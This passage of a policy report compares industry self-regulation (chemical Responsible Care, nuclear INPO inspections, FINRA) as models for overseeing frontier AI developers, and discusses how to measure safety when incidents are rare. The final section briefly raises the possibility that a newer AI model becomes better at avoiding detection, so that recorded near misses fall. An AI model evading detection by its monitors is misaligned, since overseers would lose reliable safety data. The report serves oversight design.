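The law's lapses in 2025 and 2026 offered a rough test of its importance. Michael Daniel, who leads the Cyber Threat Alliance, said he had not seen "too much change" in sharing without a long-term extension, though he thought the uncertainty might have discouraged new organisations from starting to share (Roll Call, *Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate*, 2026). But an executive at a security firm said some organisations had stopped sharing completely during the 2025 lapse (Alger, *Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 Temporarily Extended*, 2026).

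Both accounts could be true. Established members already have contracts in place and people they trust, while a new organisation's lawyers may advise it to wait. Neither man gave figures, and the lapses were too short to show what would happen if the protection ended permanently. AI developers are more like the newcomers, since they have only recently begun to share safety information.

A House bill introduced on 8 December 2026 would extend the law past its 11 December expiry as part of a measure to fund the government until 19 March (Matishak, 2026, *Major cyber info-sharing law would get a brief reprieve*). Rand Paul, who chairs the responsible Senate committee, has blocked a longer renewal because he wants it to restrict government pressure on social media companies. He will lose the chair when Democrats take control of the Senate in January. Maggie Hassan, whom Matishak expects to succeed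 him, has co-sponsored a bill to extend the law for ten years.

Renewing the law unchanged would still leave AI companies with doubts, because it doesn't specifically mention AI. Daniel believes the law's definitions could cover much of what AI companies need to share, but he wants Congress to add terms such as distillation attacks.

### The chemical industry's promises

Responsible Care was a test of whether common rules can improve an industry's behaviour without serious penalties. The US chemical industry's trade association launched the programme in 1988, four years after a gas leak at a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. Member companies had to commit to codes on matters such as pollution, accident prevention and communication with local communities. In the programme's early years, companies largely judged their own compliance.

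*Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (King and Lenox, 2000) compared members of the chemical industry's Responsible Care programme with other chemical companies, using government data on toxic emissions from 1987 to 1996, adjusted for plant size and how harmful the chemicals were. Companies that polluted more than similar firms were more likely to be members. After the programme began, members improved more slowly than non-members.

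The industry as a whole was becoming cleaner, so this doesn't mean that members' pollution rose. Members may also have differed from non-members in ways the data didn't capture. But the result is hard to reconcile with the idea that signing a common code was enough to make companies improve faster. King and Lenox concluded that self-regulation is difficult to maintain without explicit sanctions, because companies can benefit from the programme's reputation without doing the work.

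Gamper-Rabindran and Finger's *Does Industry Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?* (2013) reached a similar conclusion with data from 1988 to 2001. It estimated that membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by about 16% relative to comparable plants. But their *Testing the Effects of Self-Regulation on Industrial Accidents*, published the same year, estimated that membership reduced accidents by 69%.

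This may be because companies have stronger reasons of their own to prevent accidents. An explosion stops production and attracts reporters, while slightly higher emissions may go unnoticed. An AI code could similarly lead companies to prevent embarrassing public failures while neglecting slower or less visible harm, such as harm from poorly tested models they use internally.

In the mid-2000s, the association began requiring members to get outside certification. The studies above use data from before this requirement. Certification makes it harder for a company to claim procedures it doesn't have. But the certifiers mainly examine how a company manages safety, so a plant can pass without reducing its pollution. The auditors that AI companies are hiring under the White House accord could have the same limitation if they check that a company ran its tests but not whether the tests detect dangerous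 behaviour.

King and Lenox's method would be hard to apply to AI. They had government data on thousands of plants, including those of companies that had not joined. AI has only a few leading developers and no comparable measure of the harm they cause.

### Nuclear operators inspect each other

The nuclear industry had a case similar to the TWA crash. In 1977, a valve stuck open at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, and operators misread the situation and reduced the flow of emergency cooling water, but they recovered in time. Nobody passed on the lesson effectively. Eighteen months later, operators at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania made much the same mistake, and part of the reactor core melted.

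American nuclear companies founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) in 1979, within months of the accident at Three Mile Island. Every company that runs a commercial nuclear plant in the United States belongs to it. INPO inspects each plant about every two years with a team that includes experienced staff from other companies. The team watches people work for about two weeks, interviews them and compares what it sees with the industry's best practice, and INPO then rates the plant.

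*Hostages of Each Other* (Rees, 1994) describes how INPO presents its plant ratings to the industry's chief executives at a private meeting. An executive whose plant does badly has to face colleagues who know that another serious accident could close their plants too. The ratings also affect insurance costs. INPO doesn't publish its inspection reports, partly so that staff will speak openly.

Peer pressure had limits. INPO criticised the management of the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania for years without getting the changes it wanted. In 1987, the federal Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) shut the plant down after learning that control room operators had slept on duty. INPO then told the owner's board how serious the problems were, and the company's leaders left.

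The regulator therefore gave INPO's criticism much of its force. A plant owner who ignores INPO knows that the NRC can close the plant, and NRC staff can see INPO's findings. The NRC can also rely on INPO for some work. In the 1980s, for example, it accepted INPO's accreditation of training programmes instead of writing detailed rules itself.

US nuclear plants have performed much better since INPO began, with far fewer unplanned shutdowns. INPO probably deserves some of the credit, but the NRC also tightened its rules after Three Mile Island, and operators gained experience and improved their equipment. Because every operator joined INPO, researchers can't compare members with non-members as they did for the chemical industry.

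The AI industry, like nuclear power, has few companies, and a single disaster could harm them all. This favours cooperation, as in the incentive model, but AI developers are much stronger rivals. When INPO began, most electricity companies served separate areas and didn't compete for customers, so an engineer from one could inspect another's plant without learning much that would help her employer win business. An OpenAI engineer who spent two weeks inside Anthropic would learn a great deal that would help OpenAI compete.

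The presidential commission on the Deepwater Horizon oil spill recommended in its 2011 report, *Deep Water*, that the oil industry create a safety institute modelled on the nuclear industry's INPO. It recognised that oil companies compete more than nuclear operators do and have valuable technical secrets. It also wanted the institute to be separate from the American Petroleum Institute, the industry's main lobby group, but the industry created its Center for Offshore Safety within that group.

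An AI inspectorate could reduce the risk to trade secrets by employing permanent inspectors and barring them from working for a developer for some time after they leave. But it would lose some of the peer pressure and would have to pay well to compete for staff. Inspectors would need to visit more often than every two years, because a developer may release several models in that time. They would also have less established practice to judge against, since nobody yet knows which safeguards will work on the most capable models.

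### A self-regulatory body with real powers

The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which inspired the planned Standards Authority for Frontier AI, oversees more than 3,000 US brokerage firms and charges them fees to fund its work. Most firms that trade securities for the public have to join. FINRA writes rules, examines firms and investigates complaints. It can fine or suspend members and ban people from the industry.

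The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), a government agency, has to approve most of FINRA's rules, inspects its work and hears appeals against its penalties. Firms and individuals who lose those appeals can go to court. In November 2024, a federal appeals court ruled in a case brought by Alpine Securities that FINRA probably could not expel the firm through a fast procedure before the SEC had a chance to review the decision.

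FINRA's record is mixed. *The Market for Financial Adviser Misconduct* (Egan, Matvos and Seru, 2019) used FINRA's public records to study US financial advisers from 2005 to 2015. About 7% had a record of misconduct, such as a settled customer complaint or a regulatory penalty. Those with a record were five times as likely as the average adviser to commit new misconduct. About half lost their jobs after an offence, but other firms hired many of them.

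The study shows that FINRA left many repeat offenders in the industry, but it does not show how much misconduct would have occurred without FINRA. FINRA's records made the study possible. Customers can use them to look up an adviser's history before trusting him with their savings, and researchers can use them to check whether discipline works. If an AI authority kept all its findings private, outsiders would have no similar way to judge it.

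FINRA can also miss serious fraud despite its powers. In 2009, a committee reviewed how FINRA and its predecessor had handled the businessman Allen Stanford, whose fraud cost investors billions of dollars. Several sources had warned the organisation years earlier, but staff were unsure whether it had jurisdiction over the investments and didn't pursue the central allegation. The 2026 break-ins raised a similar problem for AI, because a test that goes wrong may fall between rules on model safety and rules on computer security.

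An AI authority would also find it harder to expel members because it would have so few. FINRA loses very little income when it expels a small brokerage. If three AI companies funded an authority equally and it expelled one, it would lose a third of its income, and the expelled company could keep developing models unless a law required membership. A government that wanted to copy FINRA would therefore have to make membership compulsory, provide a right of appeal, and give a public body the power to reject unfair rules. The SEC does much of this for brokerage, but no agency yet has the same role for frontier AI.

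### Measuring safety with few accidents

Aviation, medicine and chemicals have enough incidents for researchers to notice patterns. Serious AI incidents are still rare, and companies change their models quickly, so it will be hard to tell whether a new standard works.

Suppose that AI companies have an average of two serious incidents a year, occurring independently, and adopt a standard that has no effect. There is still a 41% chance that the next year will have one incident or none, and supporters of the standard could mistakenly claim that it had halved the risk. If the companies instead record an average of 20 near misses a year, the chance of a fall to 10 or fewer by luck is only about 1%.

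Near misses would therefore provide useful evidence much sooner, but only if companies kept reporting them in the same way. An independent search of records from before and after the change, like the one in the hospital study, could show whether they did.

Even this comparison would be uncertain because AI systems change quickly. A pilot's report from 2010 may still help someone flying the same aircraft today, whereas an AI developer may replace both its model and its safeguards within a year. Recorded near misses could then fall because the standard works or because the new model is better at avoiding detection. To help tell which, companies could introduce a new safeguard for some of their internal agents first and compare them with agents that use the same model without it.
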